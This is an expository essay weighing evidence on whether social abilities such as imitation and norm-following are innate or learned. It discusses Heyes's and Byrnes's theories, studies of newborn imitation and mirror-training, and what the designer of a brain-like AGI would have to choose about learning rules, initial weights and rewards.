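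The randomised comparison also provides little evidence about the earliest months, because the average child was nearly two when the researchers randomly assigned the children to groups. If the two groups had turned out equally well, this could have meant that care made no difference or that the important period was already over.

A lasting difference between the groups shows that ordinary care matters, but it doesn't show that social ability is simply learned. An institution deprives a child of many things at once, including a steady caregiver, conversation, play and comfort when she is upset. Some of these may teach her about people. Others may keep a developing system healthy without determining what it becomes, as oxygen does for a duckling embryo. An inherited system for dealing with people could need a reliable caregiver to mature properly, much as the monkeys' visual cortex needed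 exposure to faces.

The project's own research suggests less direct routes. *Stress sensitization* presents foster care's social enrichment as protection against heightened sensitivity to stress. *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning* links early deprivation to depression and social problems at about age 12 through deprivation's effect on children's ability to learn that one thing goes with another. Heyes thinks children build their social abilities with this kind of general-purpose learning. A child might therefore have trouble with other people because she had few chances to learn about them, because she learns less well from the chances she gets, or because stress makes it hard for her to use what she knows. The association between deprivation, learning and later problems can't fully separate these explanations, because the researchers did not experimentally vary how well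 children learned.

The outcomes also don't directly measure the abilities in dispute. Irritability and depression affect how well someone gets on with others, but an irritable adolescent may still understand what people think and which rules they follow. To test a claim about mindreading or norms, researchers would need to measure those abilities directly and check whether the details of care shape them. If children whose foster parents often discussed thoughts and feelings became better at mindreading but not at other difficult tasks, that would suggest they had learned from the conversations. The evidence would be stronger if researchers had chosen at random which foster parents to encourage to have such conversations.

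Some caution about the Bucharest project itself is also reasonable. *Interventions that address institutional child maltreatment*, a survey of research in this area, found some concerns about bias in each of six reports from the project. But it is the only randomised trial of foster care as an alternative to institutions, so other evidence on the question will usually have more serious problems.

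### Do newborns imitate?

If babies imitated in their first days, imitation would be robust to a near-total lack of practice. Heyes would find this hard to explain, because on her account children learn to connect the sight of a movement with the feeling of making it. Facial gestures would be the hardest case, because babies cannot see their own faces.

In 1977 the psychologists Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that babies two to three weeks old copied an adult who stuck out her tongue, pushed out her lips or opened her mouth. *Faces and Voices Processing in Human and Primate Brains* credits this result with introducing the popular idea of an innate module for imitation. Other researchers had trouble repeating the result. *Enactivism and neonatal imitation* reports that Ray and Heyes reviewed 37 experiments with 17 gestures and found reliable evidence of copying only for sticking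 out the tongue.

In *Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans*, Oostenbroek, Suddendorf and colleagues (2016) tried to settle the question by testing 106 babies at one, three, six and nine weeks. At each age, they presented eleven models for a minute each: four silent facial gestures, two hand gestures, three sounds, and two moving objects. The objects were a spoon poking out of a tube and a box opening, which look a little like a tongue coming out and a mouth opening. The researchers counted every gesture a baby made during each model, so they could compare, for example, how often babies stuck out their tongues while watching someone do the same with how often they did so during each of the other ten models.

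Sixty-four babies provided usable data at all four ages. A gesture passed the test only if babies made it more often after seeing it than after every other model, and none of the nine gestures passed. Babies stuck out their tongues more after seeing an adult do so than after seeing hands, objects or an adult making sounds, but no more than after seeing an open mouth, a happy face or a sad face.

With fewer comparisons, the researchers could have concluded either that newborns imitate or that they don't, depending on an arbitrary choice of control. When they used only the open mouth as a control, as many earlier studies had, babies matched tongue protrusion significantly at one week and at nine weeks. When they used only the happy face, the effect disappeared at every age.

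Requiring a gesture to beat all ten controls is strict. If babies did imitate, and each comparison had an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, the chance of passing ten independent comparisons would be only about 11 per cent. The true figure would be higher here because the comparisons all used the same matching responses and so weren't independent, but a real effect could still fail. Chance seems unlikely to explain the tongue results, however. Babies stuck out their tongues as often in response to three of the controls as they did in response to a protruding tongue. Those three were exactly the other silent facial gestures, which suggests that babies were responding to something all four faces have in common.

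Someone could reply that babies imitate roughly, by moving their mouths when they see a mouth move. The same data bear on this looser claim. Babies stuck out their tongues less at an adult saying "eee", whose mouth also moves, than at an adult silently sticking out her tongue. Oostenbroek and colleagues use this result against the idea that any active face will make babies stick out their tongues. But a baby might find a silent, moving face especially exciting, and sticking out the tongue may be one of the few things an excited newborn can do.

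Heyes (2016), in *Imitation*, concluded from the study that humans learn to imitate rather than inherit the ability. Meltzoff, Murray and colleagues (2018), in *Re-examination of Oostenbroek et al. (2016)*, argued that the study's design had made imitation harder to find, and that a different analysis of the same data showed babies imitating tongue protrusion. A 2020 follow-up, *Individual differences in neonatal “imitation” fail to predict early social cognitive behaviour*, called that reanalysis "statistically liberal" and found that babies who matched more gestures did not go on to show more advanced social behaviour, as they should have if newborn imitation were the foundation of later social understanding.

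Positive results have continued to appear. *Positive evidence for neonatal imitation* (Nagy, Pilling and colleagues, 2019) reported a frame-by-frame analysis of video of 42 babies aged three days or less. The babies imitated tongue movements, head tilts and finger gestures, according to the paper. They responded quickly at first, and later suppressed similar movements that did not match what they had been shown.

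In *Does neonatal imitation exist?*, Davis, Redshaw and colleagues combined the results of 26 papers. On average, babies produced a gesture more often after seeing it, by 0.68 of a standard deviation, a medium to large effect by psychologists' standards. But results varied greatly between studies. They tested 13 features of method that earlier reviewers had suggested as explanations, such as how long the adult performed the gesture and how the baby was sitting, and none explained the variation. Differences between research groups did explain it. Six of the sixteen groups consistently found imitation. Less precise studies also tended to report larger effects, as would happen if researchers had left small studies with negative results unpublished.

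Davis and colleagues offer two explanations. Newborns may imitate only under conditions that some laboratories create but do not describe, or they may not imitate, and choices about how to collect, analyse and publish data produced the positive average. All seven researchers had also worked on the 2016 study, and many of their critics had built careers on newborn imitation, so neither side is disinterested. The division between laboratories is still a problem for anyone who relies on the average. Supporters of newborn imitation need to name the missing condition and show that sceptical laboratories get the effect when they supply it. They have not agreed on what it might be. Some advise hiding the experimenter's face from the baby before the test, and others letting the two get acquainted.

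Even if newborns can't imitate, babies may not learn to do so in the way Heyes describes. Adult teeth appear years after birth without being learned. A connection between seeing and making a movement could likewise mature at six or eight months, around when Oostenbroek and colleagues think imitation may begin. The newborn experiments test whether the ability is present with almost no experience, not whether an older baby would have it after missing the relevant experience for months.

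### Retraining adults

Because researchers cannot deprive babies of that experience, they have tried to change what adults have learned. In 2007 Catmur, Walsh and Heyes measured the "mirror" response, in which the sight of a movement prepares the muscles that would make it. They sent a magnetic pulse to the part of the brain that controls movement, which makes muscles in the hand twitch, and a muscle that is already prepared twitches more. When people watched an index finger move, the muscle for their own index finger twitched more, and the same was true of the little finger.

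The researchers then trained people to move their index finger whenever they saw a little finger move, and the reverse. After this "counter-mirror" training, the pattern reversed, so that watching one finger move prepared the muscle for the other. Training people to make the same movement they saw did not change the response. Cavallo, Heyes and colleagues (2014) therefore argue in *Timecourse of mirror and counter-mirror effects measured with transcranial magnetic stimulation* that seeing and making many finger movements cannot alone explain the reversal, and that the pairing of what people saw with what they did must matter. *fMRI Evidence of ‘Mirror’ Responses to Geometric Shapes* reports that after adults had learned to make a fist or point when they saw particular coloured shapes, brain scans showed mirror-like responses to the shapes.

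These experiments show that general-purpose learning can create and reverse mirror responses in adults, but not that it created the original ones in childhood. A mirror response could develop without any practice and still change under training, just as a right-handed person can learn to write with her left hand. How easily an ability changes once someone has it is a different question from how robustly it develops.

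Genovese, Fanghella and colleagues found in *Does experience modulate automatic imitation?* (September 2026) that the reversal has limits. They studied automatic imitation, which makes people quicker to perform a movement when they happen to see someone else perform it. Eighty adults opened or closed their fingers according to the colour of a cue while they watched a hand that might make the same movement or the opposite one. In a separate session, half practised doing the opposite of what they saw, 720 times, and the other half practised copying it. They all repeated the first test the next day.

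Before practice, seeing the opposite movement slowed people in the first group by 47 milliseconds when the colour appeared 200 milliseconds after the hand moved. After they practised doing the opposite, it slowed them by 23 milliseconds. The effect also shrank at delays of 100, 300 and 400 milliseconds, but it never disappeared. When the colour appeared just as the hand moved, the effect hardly changed, falling from 23 milliseconds to 21. People who had practised copying showed no comparable reduction.

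Genovese and colleagues suggest that there may be two processes, a fast one that copies and a slower one that can learn any pairing. They say their results count against the theory that automatic imitation consists only of learned pairings, at least as its supporters have stated it. In a 2005 experiment by Heyes and others, this kind of training had abolished the effect, but the task was simpler and each group had only ten people. Results from studies with magnetic pulses also conflict on timing. One study found that training changed only the later part of the mirror response, while Cavallo and colleagues found that it changed every part they tested.

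The new result doesn't show that the fast process is innate. An adult has spent decades watching her own hands do what she feels them doing, and 720 trials may be far too few to outweigh that. The child with the Beta(80,20) prior was just as slow to change her mind, and her prior could have come from experience. Genovese and colleagues accept that much longer training might affect the fast process too, and that experience may have built it. All of these experiments used hands, which people can see, so they are weaker evidence about how a baby learns to match a face, because she can't see her own and has to rely on mirrors or on adults who copy her.

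### Imitation as separate claims

The question of whether imitation is an instinct or a gadget conflates several claims about bias and robustness, and the evidence for them differs.

| Claim | Kind of claim | Verdict so far |
|---|---|---|
| Newborns make a gesture more often after seeing it than after seeing any other | Bias | Opposed by Oostenbroek and colleagues; Meltzoff and colleagues dispute this for the tongue |
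| Newborns stick out their tongues more at a tongue than at hands, objects or an adult making sounds | Bias | Supported, but excitement could explain it |
| With equal practice, babies connect a sight with the matching movement faster than with a different one | Bias | Untested by these experiments |
| Newborns match gestures whichever laboratory tests them | Robustness | Opposed by Davis and colleagues |
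| Babies come to imitate even if neither mirrors nor adults show them their own movements | Robustness | Untested by these experiments |
| Adults' mirror responses survive brief training with mismatched movements | Robustness | Opposed for muscle twitches; partly supported for automatic imitation |

The two untested claims matter most to the dispute. The claim about equal practice is close to Turner and Walmsley's moderate nativism. Heyes would expect it to be false if babies have had no earlier practice with the movements. Heyes would also reject the claim about mirrors and adults, which a believer in an imitation module would accept. *The functions of imitative behaviour in humans*, which supports the learning account, goes further and predicts that if the people around a baby always moved their feet when she moved her hands, and she had no mirrors, she would develop a counter-mirror system,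 in which the sight of moving feet prepared her hands to move.

Nobody should raise a baby like that, but a milder experiment might be acceptable. Researchers could choose a facial gesture that young babies make only occasionally, such as puffing out their cheeks. For a few weeks, one randomly chosen group of parents would puff out their own cheeks whenever their baby did, and another group would raise their eyebrows instead. If babies learn any reliable pairing equally well, those in the second group should learn to puff out their cheeks at raised eyebrows about as fast as those in the first group learn to match. If the first group learns much faster, babies of that age have a bias towards matching. Researchers would then have to repeat the experiment with younger babies, whose parents had not yet spent months copying their faces.

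## Where does a brain-like design draw the line between built-in and learned?

The experiment with parents puffing out their cheeks might show that babies learn matching gestures faster than other gestures. It wouldn't show what in their brains causes this, which anyone building a machine on the brain's design would need to know. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, has proposed an answer for the brain as a whole. He divides the brain into parts that are useless until they learn and parts that work without learning, rather than sorting abilities into innate and learned ones.

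### What "learning from scratch" means

In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised January 2026), Byrnes says a system learns from scratch if its output at first helps the organism no more often than chance would, and becomes useful only through learning during the individual's lifetime. His examples include a neural network whose connection strengths, or "weights", start out random, and a blank flash drive. In the brain, the clearest case is the hippocampus, which is involved in memory, because recalling memories can't help an animal that has none.

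This definition allows a lot of built-in structure. Genes may specify the learning rule, the large-scale wiring, and settings such as how fast each region learns and at what age. If the cortex, the brain's outer layer, had 50,000 regions, each with its own learning rule, Byrnes would still say it learned from scratch.

A system that learns from scratch can therefore have strong learning biases. Convolutional networks, which analyse images, look for patterns among neighbouring pixels and treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears. That helps them learn about images, but a network with random weights still can't tell a cat from a car. In the earlier Beta example, the definition allows a cortex that needs unusually few frowns to learn to expect disapproval in 80 per cent of cases, but not one that correctly expects this before the child has any experience.

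Learning from scratch also does not require learning from other animals or the surroundings. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can evaluate how good a song sounds but has no instructions for producing one. The bird could learn to sing by trial and error. People would probably call its song innate because no other bird taught it, even though the bird had to learn how to produce it.

### Two subsystems

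Byrnes proposes that more than 90 per cent of the human brain, by volume, learns from scratch, and he calls this portion the Learning Subsystem. It includes the cortex and the striatum, a group of structures beneath the cortex, which together make up about 80 per cent of the brain. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, adds about another 10 per cent. Byrnes groups some parts of the amygdala, which is involved in fear and other emotional reactions, with the cortex and others with the striatum. His earlier figure was 96 per cent, but in 2024 he removed two structures that no longer seemed to fit, and he expects to find minor exceptions.

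The hypothalamus and brainstem make up most of what he calls the Steering Subsystem, which holds genetically specified circuits. Some of these circuits produce behaviour directly. In mice, one brainstem circuit detects an approaching bird and another makes the mouse run. Others send rewards and other training signals to the Learning Subsystem. For instance, they make food rewarding to a hungry animal, and the rest of the brain learns how to get it. In the magazine Asterisk, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone uses this division to explain why squirrels learn to bury nuts and humans learn to deceive one another, although the learning parts of their brains have largely the same structure.

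The line between the subsystems separates components, and a single ability can use components from both. To feel sorry for a colleague who has lost her job, you have to understand what a job is and what losing it will mean for her. You learned all of that, but you could understand it and still not care. Byrnes thinks caring depends on steering circuits. Following a norm likewise takes a learned understanding of the rule and a reason to comply. Byrnes uses "social instincts" to mean the innate reactions and drives that lead to compassion, friendship, spite and norm-following, not those abilities themselves. So an ability could depend on a social instinct in his sense and still be what Heyes calls a gadget.

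His main example is a drive to feel liked or admired. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (revised in 2025) argues that this drive is innate because children want admiration from an early age, even when it brings them no obvious benefit, and because people everywhere seem to want it. It also points out that the drive's strength varies greatly between people, and that some psychopaths seem to lack it. As with norms, a trait that is universal or appears early could still be learned. Large differences between people don't show that a trait is innate either, since people also differ greatly in how well they read.

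Research on rodents gives him better support. Marblestone describes work from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard, which found circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and increase social contact when the mice are reunited. The hypothalamus can therefore produce a social motive in a mammal, but nobody has found a human circuit for wanting admiration.

### How can a fixed circuit respond to an insult?

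Suppose your acquaintance Rita makes a remark about politics that implies you are stupid. To understand it, you need concepts of Rita, politics and implied meaning. If the cortex learns from scratch, you acquired all of these during your life, and your experience determined which cells become active when you recognize the insult. Genes therefore can't connect those particular cells to a circuit that makes insults hurt.

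Byrnes calls this a symbol-grounding problem, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's term for the problem of how symbols become connected to what they stand for. Saying only that the brain learns the connection doesn't solve it, because learning needs a signal that indicates when the connection is right, and it isn't obvious that a circuit that can't recognise insults could supply one. Byrnes admits that someone could conclude that there is no solution and that he is wrong about learning from scratch.

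Byrnes's preprint *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) combines several mechanisms into a possible solution. A 2024 version explains them step by step, starting with fear of spiders. The superior colliculus, a part of the brainstem that processes vision, reacts to crude patterns such as something small that skitters, so it may react to a centipede and miss a spider that keeps still. When it reacts, the body becomes alert and tense. Byrnes thinks that similar detectors respond to human faces, voices and ways of walking, and that they all switch on a single signal, which he calls "thinking of a conspecific" (a member of one's own species).

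Next, cells in the amygdala and striatum receive activity from the cortex and learn to predict what the steering circuits will do. This is supervised learning, in which a learner adjusts its predictions to match a correct answer. In a simplified version, the connection between a concept and a reaction has a strength w, which is also the predicted reaction when the person thinks of that concept. Each encounter changes w by

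Δw = η(s − w)

where s is 1 if the steering circuit reacts and 0 if it doesn't, and η is the learning rate. If w starts at 0 and η is 0.5, the prediction rises to 0.5 after one fright and 0.75 after two. The prediction can itself set off the reaction, so a person may tense up when someone tells her there is a spider behind her. The cells that represent spiders still have no label, but they now activate a circuit with a fixed effect.

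This could easily go wrong if a spider appears while someone is daydreaming about Taylor Swift, because the daydreamer might learn to fear Taylor Swift. Byrnes suggests that the brainstem prevents this by forcing the person's attention onto what they see, which ends the daydream. The learning rate would also be zero whenever the person was imagining things rather than looking at them. He uses a similar idea to explain why goslings follow the object they see 13 to 16 hours after hatching, even if it is a boot. A crude detector would train the predictor during those hours, and the learning rate would then drop to zero permanently. He offers this as a plausible sketch and says he hasn't read the research on imprinting closely.

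Social feelings need a further step, because a steering circuit has to respond to how someone else feels. A predictor learns from your own experience to connect the idea of stress with your body's stress reaction. When you notice your boss Zoe, the conspecific signal briefly stops you from attending to your own body. Your cortex is now modelling Zoe, so if the idea of stress becomes active, it is about her. The predictor sends its usual signal to the steering circuits, and the conspecific signal marks the feeling as someone else's. The learning rate is zero at that moment, so the predictor doesn't unlearn the connection when your own body is calm.

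Byrnes proposes that one circuit then produces both compassion and spite. Roughly, its reward is

R = a × f × p

where p is how pleased the other person seems (negative if she seems displeased), f runs from −1 for an enemy to 1 for a friend, and a is how important the encounter feels. A friend's pain gives a negative reward and an enemy's pain a positive one.

The same circuit could make people want others to like them. It tends to be most active when someone makes eye contact or starts talking to you, and at those moments that person is usually thinking about you. You would therefore learn to want people to feel pleased when they think about you. Byrnes believes this drive is central to norm-following and status-seeking. If Rita looks at you with contempt, the circuit needs only signals that someone who matters seems displeased, not a concept of an insult. Because predictors generalise,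 you may react the same way when a friend tells you that Rita insulted you.

A cheerful insult is harder to explain. If a friend laughs happily at how stupid you are, p is positive, so R should be positive too, but the remark may still hurt. Byrnes says that his examples are oversimplified at best and that people have many other social circuits. He would presumably need one of those to explain the hurt.

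He argues that steering circuits can respond to what another person seems to feel, but not directly to what she sees or thinks. They have signals for pain and arousal, but none for a saxophone she might be looking at, for example. An innate reaction to someone's false belief, separate from any feeling, would therefore be evidence against his account.

### What the evidence supports

The table separates findings about the brain from what Byrnes adds to them.

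| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus control some social behaviour | Established |
| The superior colliculus helps animals turn towards sudden sights and sounds | Established |
| The cortex has little control over newborns' movements | Supported by reviews Byrnes cites |
| The cortex, striatum and cerebellum learn from scratch | Hypothesis; many evolutionary psychologists would probably reject it |
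| Brief shifts of attention let steering circuits respond to other people's feelings | Hypothesis; Byrnes feels "pretty good" about it |
| One circuit produces compassion, spite and the wish to be liked | Hypothesis that Byrnes calls speculative |

Marblestone is sympathetic to the theory but calls it "far from validated in its details". He cites a 2023 study that found a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. We would expect this if those regions held many specialised circuits, but it doesn't show that the cortex starts out random.

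Byrnes has a more direct argument for randomness. The adult cerebellum contains about 50 billion granule cells, which seem to mix incoming signals in many different combinations. If the combinations are random, other cells can't use them until they have learned which ones are informative. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, and recording even one yes-or-no choice for each granule cell would take more than six gigabytes. Genes could still produce an orderly arrangement by following a short rule, so this calculation alone doesn't establish randomness. Byrnes also points out that genetically identical fruit flies have different connections in a region that seems to do a similar job, though he is less certain about animals with backbones.

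### Is the cortex useful at birth?

Byrnes's hypothesis implies that anything useful a newborn does without having learned it must come from outside the Learning Subsystem. But Buiatti and colleagues (2019) reported that the cortex of newborns responds to face-like patterns. That seems to be evidence of early structure in a region that Byrnes thinks starts out random.

Byrnes asks three questions about findings from newborns: whether the result is reliable, whether the baby could already have learned the behaviour, and which part of the brain controls it. The long dispute over whether newborns copy an adult's protruding tongue has made him wary of newborn findings. Even if the finding about faces is reliable, a response in the cortex doesn't show that the cortex is guiding the baby's behaviour. Brainstem detectors might also draw the baby's attention to faces and so strengthen the cortical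 response. Byrnes would find it much harder to explain a cortex that guided babies towards faces before they had seen any and without help from the brainstem. The monkeys that grew up without seeing faces fit his view fairly well, because their cortex did not form normal face patches.

A commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that cells in the visual cortex respond selectively to lines at particular angles even in animals whose eyelids researchers had kept closed. Byrnes asked whether this would still happen without retinal waves, the activity the eye generates by itself before it receives any images. The commenter replied that blocking those waves disrupts the cortex substantially. The cortex may therefore learn from the waves before birth, but it could also need them only for normal growth, without learning anything from them.

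Theories of "core knowledge" challenge Byrnes more broadly. Spelke (2023), in *Précis of What Babies Know*, argues that humans have six specialised systems that emerge early in infancy, guide children's learning and keep working throughout life. Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024), in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, studied one such ability, acting as though hidden objects still exist. They raised chicks in a virtual world, where each chick became attached to a moving object. Over four days, the chicks saw the object go behind one of two screens thousands of times. When the screens came down, the object was always where it had disappeared for four of the chicks, and always on the opposite side for the other four. In the test, all eight spent more time near the screen where the object had disappeared, at least for the first 15 to 30 seconds, and the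 two groups did not differ.

*Woods' new preprint on object permanence*, a post by Byrnes that he calls quick and poorly researched, offers several explanations. The chicks might have a learning bias too strong for four days of contrary evidence to overcome, or they might have learned from retinal waves in the egg. Byrnes suspects that a fixed brainstem circuit tracks where something important was last seen, and that it works only because real objects don't jump from place to place.

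All of these explanations fit the behaviour, and the experiment did not test which part of the brain produced it. Byrnes's hypothesis risks becoming untestable if he can always attribute an early ability either to the brainstem or to learning before birth. To refute it, researchers would need to find useful behaviour that depended on the cortex but not on anything the cortex had learned. Spelke's claim that core systems function throughout life suggests another test. If the same system in the cortex supported an ability both in adults and in newborns who could not yet have learned it, Byrnes would be wrong about that part of the cortex.

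### Do steering circuits need experience too?

Developmental systems theorists would object to the other half of the division too, because steering circuits also have to develop and can change with experience. Byrnes accepts that they change. In mice, for example, winning fights changes a circuit in the hypothalamus and makes the animal more aggressive, which he compares to a computer program keeping a count. Such a circuit may have only one adjustable value, whereas a system that learns from scratch can have millions and would probably learn better if it were larger. He accepts that intermediate cases may exist in principle but says the examples he meets are usually clear.

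That explains how a circuit can change without learning from scratch, but not how it came to exist. If Gottlieb's ducklings prefer their mother's call because of a brainstem detector, the duckling calls they heard in the egg may have helped that detector form, though Byrnes could say they only adjusted it. "Genetically specified" can therefore only mean that a circuit's development is robust, happening in much the same way under the conditions a species normally meets.

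The commenter also asked when the brain counts as "initialised", since its cells are already active while its connections form. Byrnes replied by asking instead whether a program that did the same useful things as the cortex, for the same reasons, might look like an algorithm that learns from scratch. That is a sensible question for an engineer, but a biologist still wouldn't know from it when to look for random connections.

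These objections leave much of his division intact. A circuit that needs particular sounds to develop still differs greatly from a cortex that can learn chess, French or the rules of daxing. Developmental systems theorists could accept that difference without agreeing that genes alone specify the circuit.

### Byrnes and Heyes on norms

Byrnes and Heyes both think that general learning accounts for most of human social life, and that much of what genes contribute comes through changes in motivation and attention. Unlike Sripada and Stich, neither proposes a dedicated mechanism for acquiring norms. Byrnes's theory is also compatible with Heyes's gadgets, since other people affect what the cortex learns.

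Heyes and Byrnes describe norm-following differently, partly because they are explaining different parts of it. Heyes mainly wants to explain how people come to reason explicitly about rules, which she credits to conversation and cultural evolution. Byrnes focuses mainly on why people care about following them, which he attributes to the drive to feel liked and admired. A child could get that drive from her steering circuits and still need years of conversation to understand what "fair" means.

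Heyes and Byrnes may disagree about approval itself. Heyes accepts that children inherit a sensitivity to social rewards, but thinks they learn to expect approval when things go the adult's way. Byrnes thinks an inherited circuit makes it rewarding to believe that someone important is pleased with you, even if you learn this from a third person and get nothing else from it. Behaviour alone may not separate the two accounts, because a child who has learned that pleased adults bring good things would also welcome hearing that an adult was pleased. Byrnes suggests looking in the brain instead, by finding the cells that detect other members of the species and testing the cells they connect to, one group at a time. If researchers found his proposed signal this way, they could switch it off in an animal and study what happened to its social behaviour.

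Neither account fully explains why a three-year-old scolds the puppet. Wanting the adult to like her gives her a reason to play the game correctly, but correcting the puppet pleases the adult only if the adult cares how it plays. If approval is the main reason for her protest, she should protest less when no adult can hear her, unless correcting others has become a habit. Researchers could test this with children whose parents rarely praise them for correcting others.

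## What must the designer of a brain-like AGI decide?

The designer of a brain-like AGI has to write down its starting state as code and numbers, so she can say exactly what was there before training, whereas psychologists can only infer what a toddler had in her head before anyone corrected her. But the designer may still be unable to say which behaviours she built in, because what the machine does later also depends on what happens to it.

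### Eight simulated fish

In 2004, researchers raised young zebrafish with companions of one colouring and found that they later preferred fish with that colouring, regardless of their own. In *Parallel development of social preferences in fish and machines* (2023), McGraw, Lee and Wood repeated the study with eight simulated fish. Each one saw through a 64-by-64-pixel camera and could swim forward or turn. Its neural network began with random connection weights. Its only reward came from curiosity. It predicted what it would see after each movement and got a bigger reward when its prediction was further off.

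Four orange fish grew up together in a white virtual cup, and four blue fish in another. After a million steps, the researchers stopped the learning and let each fish swim between an orange shoal and a blue one. All eight preferred the colour they had grown up with. When the researchers put all eight in one tank, the fish grouped by colour.

The starting code contains no preference for orange fish or for groups, yet it led to both in a cup full of orange fish. An orange-raised fish owes its preference to its upbringing when compared with a twin raised among blue fish, but may owe it to its design when compared with a fish designed without curiosity. As with the corn plants, we can't say whether the preference is built in without choosing a comparison.

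Even "before training" is ambiguous unless the designer says which stage of training she means. Engineers often train a network in stages and can copy its weights into another machine, so what one machine learned can be the starting state of the next. Once the designer specifies a stage, however, she can give a definite answer, because she has records of each one.

Choosing a shoal is much simpler than following a norm. According to *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026), it is especially hard to give simulated learners social partners and teachers on a large scale.

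### Two routes to a safe AGI

Byrnes describes two routes to a brain-like AGI that people could trust. On the controlled route, designers choose what the machine should want, such as to design a better solar cell without catastrophic side effects, and try to give it that motive. On the social-instinct route, they work out which circuits in the Steering Subsystem (the genetically specified part of the brain) lead people to care about one another. They then put edited versions of those circuits into the machine. They would trust it because they understood how its motives arise, even if they couldn't say exactly what those motives were.

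Byrnes recommends working on both. Designers could combine them, and nobody knows whether either will succeed. He is somewhat more hopeful about the social-instinct route, because social instincts can produce kindness in humans, whereas there is no natural example of a controlled general intelligence.

Designers who take the social-instinct route need to know how drives and experience combine, which a list of human instincts wouldn't tell them. Byrnes suggests that designers might remove jealousy and strengthen compassion. But a sense of fairness may develop from the same innate reactions as jealousy, so a machine without jealousy might not care about fairness either.

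The designer also cannot simply look at how people turn out. That would work only if the machine were like a human in every respect, and it almost certainly won't be, since it is unlikely to grow up with a human body in a human community. A good home would not be enough by itself. Byrnes notes that people have raised wolves and chimpanzees in loving families, sometimes with terrible results. But he also warns against assuming that the right drives make experience unimportant, since people from different cultures come to hold very different ideas of a good life.

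The controlled route raises the same problem in another form, because training can give a machine motives that nobody intended. On either route, the designer must decide seven things: the architecture and learning rules, the initial weights, the rewards, which inputs the system attends to, when it can still change, the social environment it trains in, and the range of later environments in which it must still behave as intended.

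### Learning rules and initial weights

Dupoux and colleagues propose a way to avoid making many of these decisions by hand. A set of parameters, which they compare to a genome, would fix the architecture, the initial weights and a controller that directs learning. The machine would learn throughout its life while the controller stayed the same. An outer process, analogous to evolution, would adjust the parameters to improve how well the machines did over their lives. The designer would specify only the measure of success and the environments. Because a whole life counts as one data point, the outer process might need millions of simulated lives. The proposal is a blueprint, and Dupoux and colleagues think fully autonomous learning systems of broad scope are probably decades away.

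A designer who chooses the architecture by hand can learn most from human and animal evidence about which specialised parts form without being specified in advance. If monkeys' face patches form because monkeys look straight at faces, a machine may not need a region reserved for faces. Evidence that people use the same computations for social and other learning would suggest that one learning rule might be enough for both. The designer can ignore the argument over whether a specialised region in an adult brain is a sign of an instinct.

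A designer can build learning biases into a machine's initial weights as well as its architecture. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) treats the two as separate sources of bias. The best-known attempt to put a chosen bias into the weights is *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (McCoy and Griffiths, 2025).

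Ordinary training changes a network's weights, θ, to reduce its errors on one task, L(θ). McCoy and Griffiths looked for starting weights that would do well after a little training. If U(θ) is the set of weights that results from a short period of training on a few examples, their procedure changes θ to reduce

L(U(θ))

which measures the errors that remain on new examples. They did this 25,000 times, each time with an invented language from a Bayesian model that favours simple rules. One such language consists of the strings AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. The network could then learn 56 test languages from nearly as few examples as the Bayesian model needed. A network with the same architecture but random starting weights needed about ten times as many as the Bayesian model.

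Well, Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in their *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning"*, object that good starting weights are not a prior. A learner that uses Bayes' rule to find the most probable hypothesis will, in effect, minimise

−log P(D | H) − log P(H)

The second term penalizes improbable hypotheses however long the learner trains. The network starts from a good initial state, but training then reduces only its errors on the data, which correspond to the first term. In the original study, the network went through each set of 10 or 100 examples only 6 to 15 times. When Well and colleagues trained it for longer, its predictions for new strings got worse.

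They also tested a language in which a run of As is followed by an equally long run of Bs. After training on 1,000 strings with at most 16 of each letter, the network correctly ended strings with up to 38 of each but got every longer string wrong, although the Bayesian model had learned the rule. *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* (2025) adds that the prior a network acquires this way depends on its architecture and may not be the one its designers intended.

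These objections do not cast doubt on the faster learning, but they matter to anyone who wants an expectation to last. In the Beta example, ten violations without disapproval lowered one child's estimate from 0.80 to 0.40. Going over the same ten violations again should not change the estimate, but a network that treated each of ten passes as new evidence would lower it to 0.07. A designer could prevent this by limiting the training or by making the expectation a permanent part of what the network optimises.

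Knowing how fast people learn when researchers control what they experience, as in the proposed experiment with frowns and a buzzer, would help the designer choose an expectation, but the designer doesn't need to know whether the expectation came from genes or early experience. Kumar (2026), in *Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?*, argues that evolution gave people a bias towards treating language as a guide to action. He cites a study in which children copied an adult's pointless actions, while chimpanzees skipped them. Children could have learned to do this, and Kumar presents no new data. But whether or not he is right about evolution, engineers already give language models a similar tendency, as he points out, by training them on instructions paired with suitable responses.

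### A reward for happy faces

Rewards determine what the machine will try to achieve. Rewarding it for gaining approval requires a way to detect approval, which is difficult to build if the machine's learned concepts form what *Neuroscience of human social instincts* calls "a large unlabeled data structure". A designer can avoid this problem by adding a separate detector.

Kingsford (2022), in *A General, Evolution-Inspired Reward Function for Social Robotics*, wrote a reward of this kind for robots that deal with people. Software estimates the emotions in nearby faces and voices, and the reward at each moment is

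r = k₁(w₁ · x₁) + k₂(w₂ · x₂)

Here x₁ lists the strength of each emotion in people's faces, and w₁ lists how desirable each emotion is. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The second term does the same for voices, and k₁ and k₂ set how much each source counts.

Kingsford tested this on 437 ten-second clips from YouTube, each with a human rating of how desirable it would have been for a robot to cause the scene. The reward had a correlation of 0.491 with these ratings, so it accounted for about a quarter of their variation. The software often misclassified lively but neutral scenes as fear or anger. COVID restrictions prevented experiments with robots, so the study doesn't show whether a robot could learn social skills from this reward.

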